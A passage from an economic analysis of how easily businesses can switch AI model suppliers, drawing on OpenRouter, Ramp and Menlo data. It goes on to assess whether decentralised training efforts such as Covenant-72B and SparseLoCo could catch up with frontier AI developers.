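| Volume contracts | Cloud or developer | Losing a discount or paying for unused capacity |

Prompts, the written instructions that a firm gives a model, are harder to transfer between models than they look. Suppose an insurer uses AI to sort claims. It tests its prompt on several hundred old claims and rewords it until the error rate is low enough. Another model may respond differently to the same words. In a 2023 experiment, Melanie Sclar and colleagues changed only the formatting of prompts, such as spacing and punctuation, and one model's accuracy varied by up to 76 percentage points. A format's performance with one model was a poor guide to its performance with another. Today's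 models are probably much less sensitive to formatting, but the insurer would still have to check. It can reuse the old claims, so a firm with good tests can change models more cheaply than one that relies on its staff's impressions.

A firm can often change its AI model without changing its cloud provider. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all sell access to Anthropic's Claude alongside other developers' models, so a firm may be able to leave Anthropic without moving its data or signing with a new supplier. Leaving Microsoft's cloud could be more work, even if the firm kept the same model.

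Employees form some of their AI habits outside work. OpenAI's *The state of enterprise AI* (2025) credits ChatGPT's popularity with consumers, more than 800 million of whom were using it each week, with speeding up its spread in business. Employees who use ChatGPT at home need less training to use it in the office, which gives OpenAI an advantage over unfamiliar companies, even those with cheaper models.

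Security reviews can delay a switch even between models from the same developer. *OpenAI regains ground in the corporate AI market* (Kitson, 2026) reports that the economist Ara Kharazian suggested high costs and strict rules on data storage had held back Anthropic's Fable model. Anthropic had told users that it would keep their data for 30 days.

Little of Anthropic's business is locked into long contracts yet. The company warns in its filing for a stock market listing that many customers can reduce their use or leave with little or no notice, according to *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026). Anthropic has been offering lower rates to large customers that commit to a minimum spend over several years and give up the right to cancel. Customers had committed to $10.8 billion of future purchases by the end of June and $13.8 billion by the end of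 September, according to Sacra's company profile, *Anthropic*. The September figure is less than 11 weeks of revenue at the third quarter's rate. Commitments grew by 28% over the quarter while revenue grew by 47%, so contracts covered a shrinking share of the business.

AI developers sometimes force their customers to move. In August 2025, OpenAI gave a year's notice that it would close its Assistants API, which stored conversations and files for other companies' programs. Those companies had to rebuild on a newer OpenAI service or a competitor's. Such deadlines weaken lock-in, because a firm that has to rebuild anyway can change suppliers with little extra work.

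### What it costs to move

A firm that spends $2 million a year on AI would save $600,000 a year by moving to a rival system that is 30% cheaper. If new tests, software changes, training and a security review cost $900,000, the firm would recover that cost after 18 months. If the price gap closed after a year, the firm would have lost $300,000 by moving.

AI prices change quickly enough to make this a serious risk. Kharazian reports that the average price that customers of the finance platform Ramp paid for a given amount of AI use fell by 21% in a single month in autumn 2026, though some of this fall may reflect a shift to cheaper models. Even if the rival stays 30% cheaper, the saving shrinks as both prices fall. If both prices halve and the firm uses no more AI than before, it saves only $300,000 a year. If the saving shrinks steadily, halving every year, the total never exceeds about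 $866,000, so the move never pays for itself.

The current supplier can also keep the customer without matching the rival's price. If the firm expects the price gap to last two years, staying costs $4 million, while moving costs $3.7 million: $2.8 million in fees plus the $900,000 cost of switching. The supplier can match that total by cutting its yearly price by 7.5%, from $2 million to $1.85 million, even though the rival charges 30% less.

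Joseph Farrell and Paul Klemperer reviewed the economics of lock-in in *Coordination and Lock-In* (2007). Suppliers know that they can charge locked-in customers more later, so they compete hard for new ones with introductory offers and low prices. This competition sometimes gives customers as good a deal overall as a market without lock-in. But Farrell and Klemperer concluded that incompatible products more often weaken competition and strengthen established firms. Today's low AI prices could therefore be partly a way to win customers who will later find it harder to leave.

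Firms rarely have to move everything at once, though. Suppose half of the $2 million pays for simple summaries, which cost $100,000 to move, and the other half pays for agents, which cost $800,000 to move. If moving either half saves $300,000 a year, the firm would recover the cost of moving the summaries in four months and the agents in 32. It would probably move the summaries and leave the agents, so its supplier would keep the work that is hardest to transfer.

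Switching also costs less when the firm is already planning an upgrade. If it would have spent $500,000 testing its current supplier's next model anyway, changing suppliers at that point costs only $400,000 more, which it recovers in eight months.

### Frequent changes on OpenRouter

Most of the detailed data on how people choose models comes from the marketplace OpenRouter, which measures use in tokens, the short fragments of text that a model reads and writes. Demirer and colleagues found that the most popular model usually stayed on top for only a few months. The ten leading models of December 2025 accounted for about 60% of use, and none of them had existed that February.

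The ranking of the leading companies changed too. Anthropic had half of all use early in 2025, Google had just over 40% by the middle of the year, and xAI took a large share from both after it released a fast, cheap coding model in August. Use was much more concentrated within individual kinds of work than overall, with a Herfindahl-Hirschman Index close to 8,000 for translation and between 3,000 and 5,000 for programming, health and marketing.

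OpenRouter attracts people who change models easily. Its main benefit is that a programmer can connect to it once and then use any model. Users pay a 5.5% fee when they buy credits. A firm that plans to use one model for years has little reason to pay this fee, because it can buy directly from the developer or through its cloud provider. Demirer and colleagues also describe OpenRouter's customers as disproportionately young companies that build apps. Such companies have fewer old systems to reconnect than, for example, a bank.

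Selection of this kind can greatly exaggerate the share of firms that can change models easily. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 firms can do so and 900 cannot. If half of the flexible firms use OpenRouter and only ten of the others do, 50 of its 60 customers are flexible, or 83%, compared with 10% of all firms. Nagle and Yue (2025) estimate in *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy* that OpenRouter handles just under 1% of the market for running language models, so its customers could easily be this unrepresentative.

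OpenRouter's users can change models easily, so rapid turnover there is weak evidence that other businesses can leave. Loyalty there is more informative. *Demand for LLMs* (Fradkin, 2025), an early study that Demirer and colleagues later expanded, gives an example from spring 2025. Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost $3 per million input tokens, while Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro cost $1.25. Gemini also scored 72.9% on a coding test, against 60.4% for Claude without its extended reasoning. Programmers who used two popular coding tools through OpenRouter still chose Claude more often.

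Fradkin suggests that Claude may have been better in ways the test didn't measure, that users may have trusted the brand, or that the coding tools may have worked better with it. MIT FutureTech's *What Model Releases Do and Don’t Tell Us* says researchers were surprised that older models often keep their users after better ones appear, and it offers the effort of experimenting as another explanation. A user may need only a minute to select a new model but weeks to find out whether it makes different mistakes.

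### Market shares in 2026

Ramp's payment records cover a wider range of businesses. Its index includes more than 85,000 American businesses and counts a business as an adopter in any month it pays for an AI product (Benaich, 2026, *AI adoption in 2026*). The sample includes many technology companies and leaves out large corporations that manage their expenses elsewhere. More than half of Ramp's customers pay for AI. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* found a share of only 32% in a Census survey from the winter of 2025–26, even after weighting firms by employment.

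Anthropic overtook OpenAI among Ramp's customers for the first time in April, according to Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026). The table combines Kitson's figures for May and July with Kharazian's for October.

| Share of Ramp's customers that paid | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| May 2026 | 41% | 39% |
| July 2026 | Almost 44% | About 40% |
| October 2026 | 44.8% | 40.6% |

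The lead changed only once in this period, and OpenAI's share rose slightly after it lost first place. Anthropic seems to have grown mainly by adding customers, many of whom kept paying OpenAI. This seems to count against Kitson, who took changes such as OpenAI's faster growth for part of the summer as a sign that companies regularly switch suppliers. Some businesses must have left each company, but net figures don't show them.

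SpaceXAI's share of Ramp's customers rose from 4.1% to 6.3% in October. A third company could still enter quickly, at least among businesses willing to pay for another service.

Menlo Ventures' *2026* (2026), a report on business spending, shows a much larger shift. Menlo estimates that Anthropic's share of spending on model APIs, the connections through which firms' own programs use a model, rose from 40% to 55% in a year. OpenAI's share rose from 27% to 31% and Google's fell from 21% to 9%. Menlo has invested in Anthropic, so it has a financial interest in Anthropic's reputation. The Ramp data support Menlo's claim that Anthropic leads, though they count customers rather than dollars.

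Market shares can change this much without many customers leaving, because the market is growing fast. Menlo puts businesses' total spending on using AI at $33 billion in 2025 and $177 billion in 2026. Even if every dollar of the 2025 spending had stayed with the same supplier, suppliers could have competed for the other $144 billion, or 81% of the 2026 total. If API spending grew at the same rate, Google's API revenue more than doubled even though its share fell by more than half.

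Growth cannot continue at this rate until 2036. AI spending by Ramp's customers rose by only 1.65% in October, and Kharazian warns that the spending is not spreading far beyond technology, finance and technical services. In a slower market, a new system has to take existing work from its rivals, so switching costs will matter much more than now.

### Businesses that use several systems

Businesses that use several competing systems at once, a practice economists call multi-homing, can move work between them without a new contract or security review. This appears to be common among Ramp's customers. In October, 56.8% of them paid for some AI product. The share that paid Anthropic and the share that paid OpenAI add up to 85.4%, so at least 28.6% paid both. That is half of the customers that paid for AI and nearly two-thirds of those that paid Anthropic. However, a business counts as a customer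 of both even if 500 employees use Claude and only one has a ChatGPT subscription.

Demirer and colleagues found from Microsoft's records that the share of firms using more than one model in a month on its Azure cloud rose from about 25% in mid-2023 to nearly 50% in mid-2025. Most of these firms still gave over 90% of their use to a single model, although a substantial minority gave a second model at least 15%. Demirer and colleagues think most firms were experimenting with other models rather than using different ones for different tasks.

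These records are a poor measure of how many suppliers each firm had. Nearly all the recorded use was of OpenAI's models, because Azure offered few popular alternatives at the time. A firm that used two OpenAI models therefore counted as multi-homing despite depending on one developer, while one that used GPT-4o on Azure and Claude on Amazon's cloud appeared to use only one model. The data also end in June 2025, before Azure sold Claude. A shorter version of the study that Demirer and colleagues published in the *Journal of Economic Perspectives* in 2026 uses only OpenRouter data.

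Fradkin found a more even mix in four popular apps on OpenRouter, two for coding and two for conversations with fictional characters. All four sent substantial work to several developers' models. But an app can have thousands of users who each choose a favourite, so a mix across the app does not mean that each user has an alternative ready.

Spellbook, which sells software for reviewing legal contracts, shows why it is useful to have an alternative supplier. Anthropic supplied its models and then launched a competing legal product. Sacra, citing *Forbes*, reports that Spellbook moved much of its model spending to OpenAI. Companies that build AI products are better prepared for such a move than most of their customers, but they also buy a lot of AI, so their ability to leave restrains suppliers. Anthropic's five largest customers accounted for about a quarter of its revenue in the first nine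 months of 2026.

### Cheap open models with a small share

Open-weight models would have far more customers if businesses chose only on price and measured ability. Demirer and colleagues estimate that these models cost about 90% less than closed models with similar scores on a combination of eight tests. The firm that spends $2 million a year would save $1.8 million a year by switching, and would recover the $900,000 cost of moving in six months.

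Most spending has nevertheless stayed with closed models. Nagle and Yue found that closed models had about 80% of use and over 95% of revenue on OpenRouter in 2025, at an average price six times that of open models. Open models usually matched a closed model's test scores within three to six months of its release. Many people paid for a closed model when a cheaper open one scored higher. Nagle and Yue calculate that moving this work to the higher-scoring open models would have cut average prices by over 70% and saved customers about $24.8 billion across the whole market in 2025. That total assumes that other businesses choose models much as OpenRouter's users do.

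Menlo's newer figures are similar. Open models' share of business use rose from 11% to 19% in a year, but they still account for only 4% of spending. If both shares cover the same market, closed models cost about 5.6 times as much per unit of use.

Switching costs can explain only part of this. Nagle and Yue also mention trust in familiar brands and reluctance to use foreign models, but could not separate these causes. Many of the best open models are Chinese, which matters to some American and European buyers. Test scores also don't measure some things businesses care about, such as how often a model fails halfway through a long task. A model that is cheaper per token can cost more per task if it uses more tokens or if someone has to correct its work.

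Moving would cost the firm $900,000 and save it $1.8 million a year, so the moving cost could not hold it back for long. After two years the firm would be $2.7 million ahead. If it still chose to stay, it would have to value the closed model's other advantages at more than $1.35 million a year, or face a true moving cost several times higher. On OpenRouter, where moving is unusually cheap, quality and trust are more likely reasons for staying.

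Customers have also moved towards open models and back. In Demirer and colleagues' weekly data, the open share of use on OpenRouter rose from about 25% in January 2025 to about 45% in August, then fell to about 25% in December, although they state in their introduction that it stayed below 30%. They attribute the fall largely to xAI's closed coding model. Many of these users evidently did not feel bound to open models either.

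Businesses that choose an open model can change hosts more easily than they can change models, because they keep the same weights and can keep using the same prompts. This protects them only if another host offers the model. Of the open models on OpenRouter in late 2025, 137 had a single host, 32 had two and only 14 had ten or more.

Hosts of the same model also differ in speed and reliability, and some reduce the precision of its calculations or limit how much text it can take in. This may be why price has a modest effect on which host customers use. Demirer and colleagues estimate that a host gains about 1.1% more use when it cuts its price by 1%. If customers regarded all hosts as identical, a small cut would attract nearly every customer. OpenRouter's software often chooses the host automatically, so customers' own choices account for only part of the estimated increase.

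Businesses may still move more work to open models to save money. Matt Rogers, head of the household-appliance company Mill, told Axios that the risk of businesses switching to cheaper models was "existential" for the leading developers. Customer service looks like a good candidate because Kharazian expects much of this work to suit cheaper, faster models. Customer service's share of the AI spending that Ramp could assign to a department rose from 0.8% in June to 13.3% in October.

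### Whether agents and memory make leaving harder

Investment analysts disagree about whether agents have already created strong lock-in. PitchBook's *Anthropic* (2026) argues that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, is so embedded in customers' software testing and compliance procedures that a better competing model would not displace it. It expects a model's lead on benchmarks to halve in six to twelve months but switching costs to last. An analyst in Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky* treats such deep integration as something Anthropic has yet to achieve. Neither provides data on customers who tried to leave. Sacra reports that Anthropic's existing customers spent about nine times as much as a year earlier, even after subtracting those who left, but customers may have spent more because they liked the product, not because they were locked in.

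Agents now account for a large part of AI use. Menlo, an investor in OpenRouter, reports that they generate 80% of the tokens there. But businesses may still be directing them. In *No sign of autonomous AI in spending data*, Stevens (2026) found that token use by Ramp's customers is steady through the working week and falls sharply at weekends, as their other spending does. Agents working without direction would presumably carry on over the weekend. Both findings can be true if employees give agents their tasks and the agents use thousands of times as many tokens as the employees' requests. An employee who starts and checks every task can give the next one to a different agent.

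AI also has a limited role in most firms that use it. According to *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, 57% of American adopters used it in three or fewer business functions in the winter of 2025–26. A firm that uses AI only for marketing and sales has much less to move to a new system than one whose agents also pay suppliers and manage stock.

Lock-in will probably increase where an agent runs for months, because the firm grants it permissions one at a time, corrects its mistakes and lets it keep a record of what it has learned. Anthropic's Claude Managed Agents runs such agents on Anthropic's own platform and stores their progress. Sacra reports a charge of $0.08 per active hour on top of the price of the model, so running an agent continuously would add about $700 a year. That fee is small compared with the cost of rebuilding the agent elsewhere. A shared protocol can connect a new agent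 to the firm's programs, but somebody still has to decide what the new agent may do.

Agents can also make leaving cheaper. Much of the work of moving is rewriting software, adjusting prompts and running tests, which coding agents do well. If they reduced the $900,000 cost to $300,000, the firm in the earlier example would recover it in six months instead of 18. They would help less with security reviews and changing staff habits.

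Developers already let users take some of their information with them when they leave. People have been able to download their ChatGPT conversations since 2023. Since October 2025, Claude users have been able to import their memories from ChatGPT or Gemini as text and export Claude's memories the same way. Smaller rivals have a reason to offer import tools, because these help them win customers from competitors.

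An export of this kind contains what the user and the assistant wrote. A new assistant can read that a firm prefers short reports and closes its books on the 25th, but it does not receive the old one's permissions, unfinished tasks or connections to other software. It may also act on the same notes differently, so the firm has to repeat its tests. An employee with a business account may have no right to export the company's conversations, and the company may have to collect them from hundreds of accounts. Legal rights to switch could require better exports, but they could not ensure that the new model behaves like the old one.

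Firms can avoid part of the problem by keeping the important information themselves. If an agent writes what it learns into the firm's own files, any other agent with access can read them. Anthropic's "skills" are folders of instructions and scripts for recurring tasks. Anthropic has published the format as an open standard, and OpenAI's coding agent can use skills too. A firm that works this way depends less on any one application and more on the cloud that holds its files. It also has to start early, because an agent's knowledge is much harder to reconstruct after two years of work on someone else's platform.

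## Whether dispersed groups can build models near the frontier

A customer who leaves one AI system needs another good one to move to. An open network can keep running a published model indefinitely, but models become outdated within months, and companies with large data centres have trained nearly all of the successors. If universities, small firms and volunteers could pool their machines to train a competitive model, no publisher could close the network by withholding its next version. They are still far from doing this. One of the largest attempts produced a model in March 2026 that roughly matched one Meta had released in July 2023. But engineers have made surprising progress in coping with slow internet connections, and a shortage of chips is now probably the larger obstacle.

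### Who uses the computing power

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much computing power five American developers had in use at the end of 2025. The estimates are in units of one Nvidia H100, a common AI chip, and cover research, training and inference.

| Developer | Median estimate (H100-equivalents) | 90% range | Share of the five |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 | 28% |
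| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 | 26% |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 | 19% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 | 16% |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 | 10% |

Squaring the shares gives an HHI of about 2,200, which American authorities would call highly concentrated. But five equal developers would score 2,000, so the figure mostly reflects the decision to count only five. The world had about 15.7 million H100-equivalents in December 2025, according to Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025), and the five developers used about 39% of them. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* also puts their combined share at probably under half. If every other user were tiny, the worldwide HHI would be about 340. The true figure is higher because Chinese developers and the big cloud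 companies are not tiny, but counting only the five clearly overstates the concentration.

OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of their chips from companies such as Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Oracle, and SpaceX now rents some of its own to Anthropic and Google. An owner that rents chips to several developers has power over all of them, and counting only the companies that use chips leaves out this power.

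The leading developers' share of the world's AI computing power is likely to rise. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI used 20% to 30% of it in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You) reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. New capacity worldwide has grown more slowly, by about 2.5 times a year since 2024, according to *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026). If the three developers' use grew 3.5 times a year and the world's stock grew 2.5 times, a 25% share would rise to 49% in two years.

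A dispersed group would need more chips than one big training run requires. OpenAI used roughly half of its computing power in 2025 for research and training, and Epoch AI estimates that most of the computing power OpenAI used for this work in 2024 went to experiments rather than final runs. A group that has only enough chips for the final run has to guess at what the leaders have tested.

### Why home connections are too slow

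A language model learns by predicting text and adjusting its parameters after each batch of predictions. To share this work, developers usually give every machine a full copy of the model and a different part of the batch. Each machine calculates a gradient, which lists how every parameter should change. The machines then average their gradients, apply the same changes and start the next batch. Inside a data centre, fast cables make the exchange quick enough to repeat hundreds of thousands of times.

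Epoch AI calculated how long machines would spend communicating if they trained DeepSeek's V3 model over home connections with an upload speed of 60 megabits per second. The model has 671 billion parameters. At 32 bits each, one gradient contains about 21 trillion bits, which would take four days to send. Receiving the averaged gradient at the same speed would take another four. DeepSeek's training run needed about 235,000 updates, so communication would take roughly 5,000 years. Even for a model with 600 million parameters, each update would take ten minutes.

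### Sending smaller updates less often

Researchers at Google DeepMind proposed a method called DiLoCo in 2023 that makes these exchanges much rarer. Each machine takes many training steps alone, then sends the total change in its parameters. The machines average these changes and continue from the shared result. The researchers found that machines could take up to 500 steps between exchanges with only a small loss of quality. In the DeepSeek example, that would cut communication time from 5,000 years to ten.

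The copies drift apart while they train alone, so averaging them does not give quite the same model as constant contact would. The problem gets worse with more machines. Epoch AI cites research in which going from one machine to eight had the same effect as losing a third of the computing power. If the trend continued, a run on 10,000 machines would need about six times as much computing as a run in one data centre.

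Ten years is still too long, so the updates also have to shrink. With sparsification, a machine sends only the largest changes. With quantisation, it rounds each one to a few possible values. Two bits, for example, allow four values. Both methods discard information, and error feedback recovers much of it by carrying the unsent part over to the next round:

- **Sent** = rounded version of the largest entries in (0.95 × carried over + new change)
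- **Carried over to the next round** = 0.95 × carried over + new change − sent

Suppose a machine calculates in every round that one parameter should rise by 0.4, but it sends only changes above 1. Without error feedback, it would never send this change. With error feedback, the total is 0.4 after the first round, 0.78 after the second and 1.14 after the third, when the machine sends it.

In *Overcoming the Communication-Performance Tradeoff in LLM Pretraining*, Sarfi, Thérien and colleagues (2026) combined all of these methods as SparseLoCo. They trained models with 512 million parameters on eight workers. The two methods that use local steps ran 15 of them between exchanges. Loss measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better.

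| Method | Size of each update | Exchanges | Total per worker | Final loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 1.02 GB | 2,445 | About 2,500 GB | 2.69 |
| DiLoCo | 512 MB | 163 | About 84 GB | 2.76 |
| SparseLoCo, sending 3.12% of values | 17 MB | 163 | About 2.8 GB | 2.70 |

SparseLoCo sent about 900 times less data than ordinary training and ended with almost the same loss. It also beat DiLoCo, which sent 30 times as much data as SparseLoCo. Sarfi and colleagues think this is because the carried-over changes act as a memory of the direction of training. Loss rose to 2.79 when they kept only 0.78% of the values, so machines can leave out only so much. The largest model they tested had two billion parameters. Several of the researchers work for Covenant AI, which trains models over the internet.

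### Covenant-72B

Covenant AI used SparseLoCo to train a model 36 times larger than that, with 72 billion parameters. Participants, who could join and leave as they liked, trained it on 1.1 trillion tokens of text (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, *Covenant-72B*, 2026). The company ran the project on Bittensor, the token-run network it has since been in a dispute with. Lidin and colleagues called the training run the largest of its kind when the paper came out in March.

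Each participant, or peer, trained alone for 30 steps, which took 20 minutes, and then exchanged updates with the others. It sent only the 64 largest changes in each block of 4,096 values. Each change took 2 bits for the value and 12 for its position, so each block took 896 bits. Sending the full block at 32 bits per value would have taken 131,072 bits, about 146 times as many.

The exchange took 70 seconds on average, so the chips were working about 94.5% of the time. An average of 16.9 peers contributed to each round. At that rate, covering the whole text would take about 5,500 rounds, or roughly 80 days without interruptions.

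The reported connection speeds do not quite fit these times. Each update was about 2 gigabytes, and every peer had to download up to 20 of them. At the stated limit of 500 megabits per second, downloading 20 would take more than ten minutes, so the real connections were presumably faster. Even with a ten-minute exchange, the chips would have been computing about two-thirds of the time, so the method would still have been usable.

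A common rule of thumb gives the amount of computing in a training run. For each token, every parameter takes part in about two operations when the model makes its prediction and four when it works out the changes:

6 × 72 billion × 1.1 trillion ≈ 4.8 × 10²³ operations

Training Meta's LLaMA-2-70B in a data centre on two trillion tokens took about 8.4 × 10²³ floating-point operations by the same rule. Lidin and colleagues gave both models the same seven tests.

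| Test | Covenant-72B | LLaMA-2-70B |
|---|---|---|
| Exam questions in many subjects (MMLU) | 67.1% | 65.6% |
| Easier school science (ARC-Easy) | 80.9% | 79.6% |
| Harder school science (ARC-Challenge) | 56.8% | 57.4% |
| Everyday physical tasks (PIQA) | 81.6% | 82.6% |
| Likely continuations of a text (HellaSwag) | 80.6% | 84.3% |
| Ambiguous pronouns (WinoGrande) | 75.9% | 80.4% |
| Elementary science facts (OpenBookQA) | 44.0% | 49.4% |

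Covenant-72B beat LLaMA-2-70B on two tests and lost on five, mostly by small margins, with a little over half of the computing. This is good evidence that slow connections need not ruin a large model, but poor evidence that such a model can compete today, because LLaMA-2-70B was almost three years old and Covenant AI could train on better public text than existed in 2023. Lidin and colleagues acknowledge that differences in data and method make the comparison imperfect. Covenant-72B also processed only 2,048 tokens at a time during its main training, and 8,192 after later adjustments, far too few for an agent that works through a large program.

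It did much better than earlier models trained over the internet. On MMLU, where guessing gives 25%, Prime Intellect's INTELLECT-1, with ten billion parameters, scored 32.7%, and Nous Research's Consilience, with 40 billion, scored 24.2%.

### How dispersed the training was

Each peer needed at least eight of Nvidia's B200 chips, in a server that costs several hundred thousand dollars, because training requires so much memory. It usually takes about 16 bytes per parameter, so a model of this size needs about 1.15 terabytes, far more than any home computer has.

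Control was less dispersed than the chips. A program called a validator decided whose updates counted, so whoever runs it can exclude anyone. The validator tested whether a sample of the updates improved the model on small amounts of text. If an update helped more on random text than on the text assigned to the peer that sent it, the validator gave that peer a negative score, because the peer had probably copied somebody else's work. The system also scaled every update so that no single peer could dominate the average. These checks let people train a model together without knowing each other.

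Cloudflare, an American internet company, stored the updates, and the peers collected them from there. Covenant AI chose the model's design and its training text, and changed the training schedule partway through when fewer peers took part than it had expected. The run would therefore fail the Minimum Decentralization Test, which a system fails if one party controls any layer. The finished model is much harder to control. Covenant AI published it and earlier versions from the run under the Apache licence, so another group could continue training from any of them.

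Pluralis Research has tried to remove the memory requirement by dividing the model's layers among machines. Each machine does its part of the calculation and passes the result to the next. Epoch AI reports that Pluralis shrank these results by up to 100 times and trained a model with eight billion parameters, as well as one with 7.5 billion on volunteers' machines. The method suits larger models better because doubling the width of the layers roughly quadruples each machine's calculation but only doubles the data it has to send. However, a volunteer with a few layers cannot run the model alone, so contributors could not leave with a copy unless somebody published the complete weights.

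### How long catching up would take

In December 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the largest training runs over the internet used about 1,000 times less computing than frontier runs such as Grok 4. They had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with fivefold a year at the frontier. The gap was therefore shrinking by a factor of four each year, and the time needed to close it is:

years = log(gap) ÷ log(growth of dispersed runs ÷ growth of frontier runs)

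For a thousandfold gap, this gives five years. (Epoch AI says five and a half, probably because it used unrounded figures.) If dispersed runs grew tenfold a year, the gap would halve each year and close after ten years, at the end of 2035, a year before the test date. If they grew less than about 9.4-fold a year, they would still be behind at the end of 2036.

The starting gap may be smaller than Epoch AI thought. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), Kaplan disclosed in December that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ operations to train, which is at most 210 times as many as Covenant-72B took. The table shows how many years dispersed runs would need to catch up if frontier training compute kept growing fivefold a year.

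| Yearly growth of dispersed runs | Gap of 1,000 | Gap of 210 |
|---|---|---|
| 20-fold | 5.0 | 3.9 |
| 10-fold | 10.0 | 7.7 |
| 7-fold | 20.5 | 15.9 |
| 5-fold | Never | Never |

The growth rate of dispersed training matters much more than its starting gap with the frontier. The growth rate is also less certain, because the early runs were tiny and easy to exceed. INTELLECT-1 took about 6 × 10²² operations in late 2024, and Covenant-72B took eight times as many about 15 months later, a growth rate of only about fivefold a year. At that rate, dispersed training would never catch up, but two models are too few to establish a trend, and a larger run since March would raise the rate.

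"Most" also allows for exceptions. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a discussion on the forum LessWrong, reports an Anthropic employee's clarification that the figure includes the later stages of training. Vladimir Nesov replies that Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, may have used more. He considers the case where Fable 5 took 3 × 10²⁶ operations. That would be about 630 times as many as Covenant-72B, and closing the gap would take 4.7 years at the faster rate.

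Kaplan's figure might make dispersed groups look more competitive than they are. The saving presumably comes from better methods, many of which Anthropic keeps secret, so a group that gathered the computing power for 10²⁶ operations tomorrow would probably get a worse model than Anthropic did.

### Where the chips could come from

Epoch AI looked for precedents that show how large a dispersed network could become. The most encouraging one for unpaid work is Folding@home, whose volunteers lend their computers to simulate proteins. At its peak in 2020, when people joined to help with research on COVID-19, its machines could perform 2.43 × 10¹⁸ operations per second. If they had trained a model for 100 days, they would have completed about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, which is 44 times as many as Covenant-72B took and about a fifth of Kaplan's limit. This estimate assumes that every volunteer stayed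 for the whole period and that their machines lost no time communicating.

Bitcoin shows how much people will build when they are paid for it. Epoch AI values its mining equipment and buildings at about $30 billion, enough to pay for a one-gigawatt AI data centre that could train a model using 3 × 10²⁷ operations. Bitcoin's specialised chips cannot train AI, so the comparison is only between budgets. Miners earn billions of dollars' worth of new coins each year, and an AI network would need customers or token buyers who paid as much.

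Epoch AI concludes from these precedents that dispersed training runs could become 50 to 5,000 times larger, and that their rapid growth could last three to six years. That looks too long, because at 20-fold annual growth a 50-fold increase takes 1.3 years and a 5,000-fold increase takes 2.8. Catching up with the frontier takes five years at the same rate, so the networks would have to outgrow Bitcoin long before then. As chips get cheaper, a budget like Bitcoin's would buy more computing power, but probably not enough to catch up.

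The computing used for frontier training runs cannot grow fivefold a year indefinitely either. At that rate, the largest run would need over 3,000 times as much computing as today's after five years, and almost ten million times as much after ten. If the leading developers run short of money or electricity first, dispersed networks could continue to gain on them at a much slower pace. Their chance of catching up by 2036 depends more on such a slowdown than on further improvements in communication.

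A third possible source is idle capacity. The largest data centre at the end of 2025, Anthropic's site at New Carlisle, had about 300,000 H100-equivalents, less than 2% of the world's total. More chips than that may well be idle at any moment, whereas Covenant-72B's peers contributed about 135 chips on average. But idle chips belong mostly to companies that can rent them to ordinary customers, so a network would have to outbid those customers or accept frequent interruptions.

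Epoch AI does not expect slow connections or unreliable participants to prevent much larger decentralised training runs, but it thinks dispersed groups are unlikely to gather enough chips to match the frontier this decade. They could still build useful models that are less capable than those at the frontier, and governments that monitor AI by watching large data centres would find these groups harder to track.

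### Open models from large companies

Most open-weight models come from companies that train them in data centres in the usual way, and these models are much closer to the frontier. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) uses an index that scores old and new models on one scale. For each open model, it counts the days from when a publicly available closed model first reached the same score to the release of the open model's weights.

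| Open-weight model | Developer | Days behind at release |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | Meta | 71 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek | 130 |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot AI | 95 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot AI | 64 |
| Amazon Ergo | Amazon | 175 |

Covenant-72B was about 32 months behind LLaMA-2-70B, an open model that was not the best of its time. The tests differ, so the comparison is rough, but the difference between a lag of two to six months and one of nearly three years is too large for the choice of tests to explain.

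An open model falls further behind the frontier every day until somebody releases a better one. Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights on November 4, and by December 3 its lag had grown from 64 days to 93. If an open developer released a model 64 days behind the frontier every 90 days, the lag would average 109 days and range from 64 to 154. A business that relies on open models has to plan for the longer figure. Raschka also warns that developers may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, so open models are probably further behind the models that leading developers use themselves.

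The lag is longer in some kinds of work. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reports an Epoch AI comparison in which the best open model for cybersecurity, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, matched the scores of closed models from six to seven months earlier. *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, gives the institute's July estimate of four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. The two institutions used different tests, so Epoch AI's higher figure in October does not show that the gap widened again.

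For longer tasks, Mozilla's *The state of open source AI* (2026) puts open models about 4.4 months behind closed ones. The length of task that closed models can handle had been doubling every 5.5 months, so a 4.4-month lead meant they could handle tasks about 1.74 times as long. Mozilla found that the length open models can handle had been doubling faster, every 3.9 months. If both trends continued, open models would catch up in about 11 months. That seems doubtful, because some open developers rely partly on distillation, which works only while there is a better model to copy.

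Estimates of how the gap has changed also depend on the tests. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that it is a mistake to compare several years of models on one set of benchmarks, because people design each benchmark for the models of the time. Old tests are too easy to distinguish between the best models, and new tests are too hard to distinguish between early ones. In their view, hardly anyone did economically valuable work with DeepSeek-R1, even though it was only about four months behind by Raschka's measure. They think GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do much of the coding work that drove Anthropic's rapid revenue growth.

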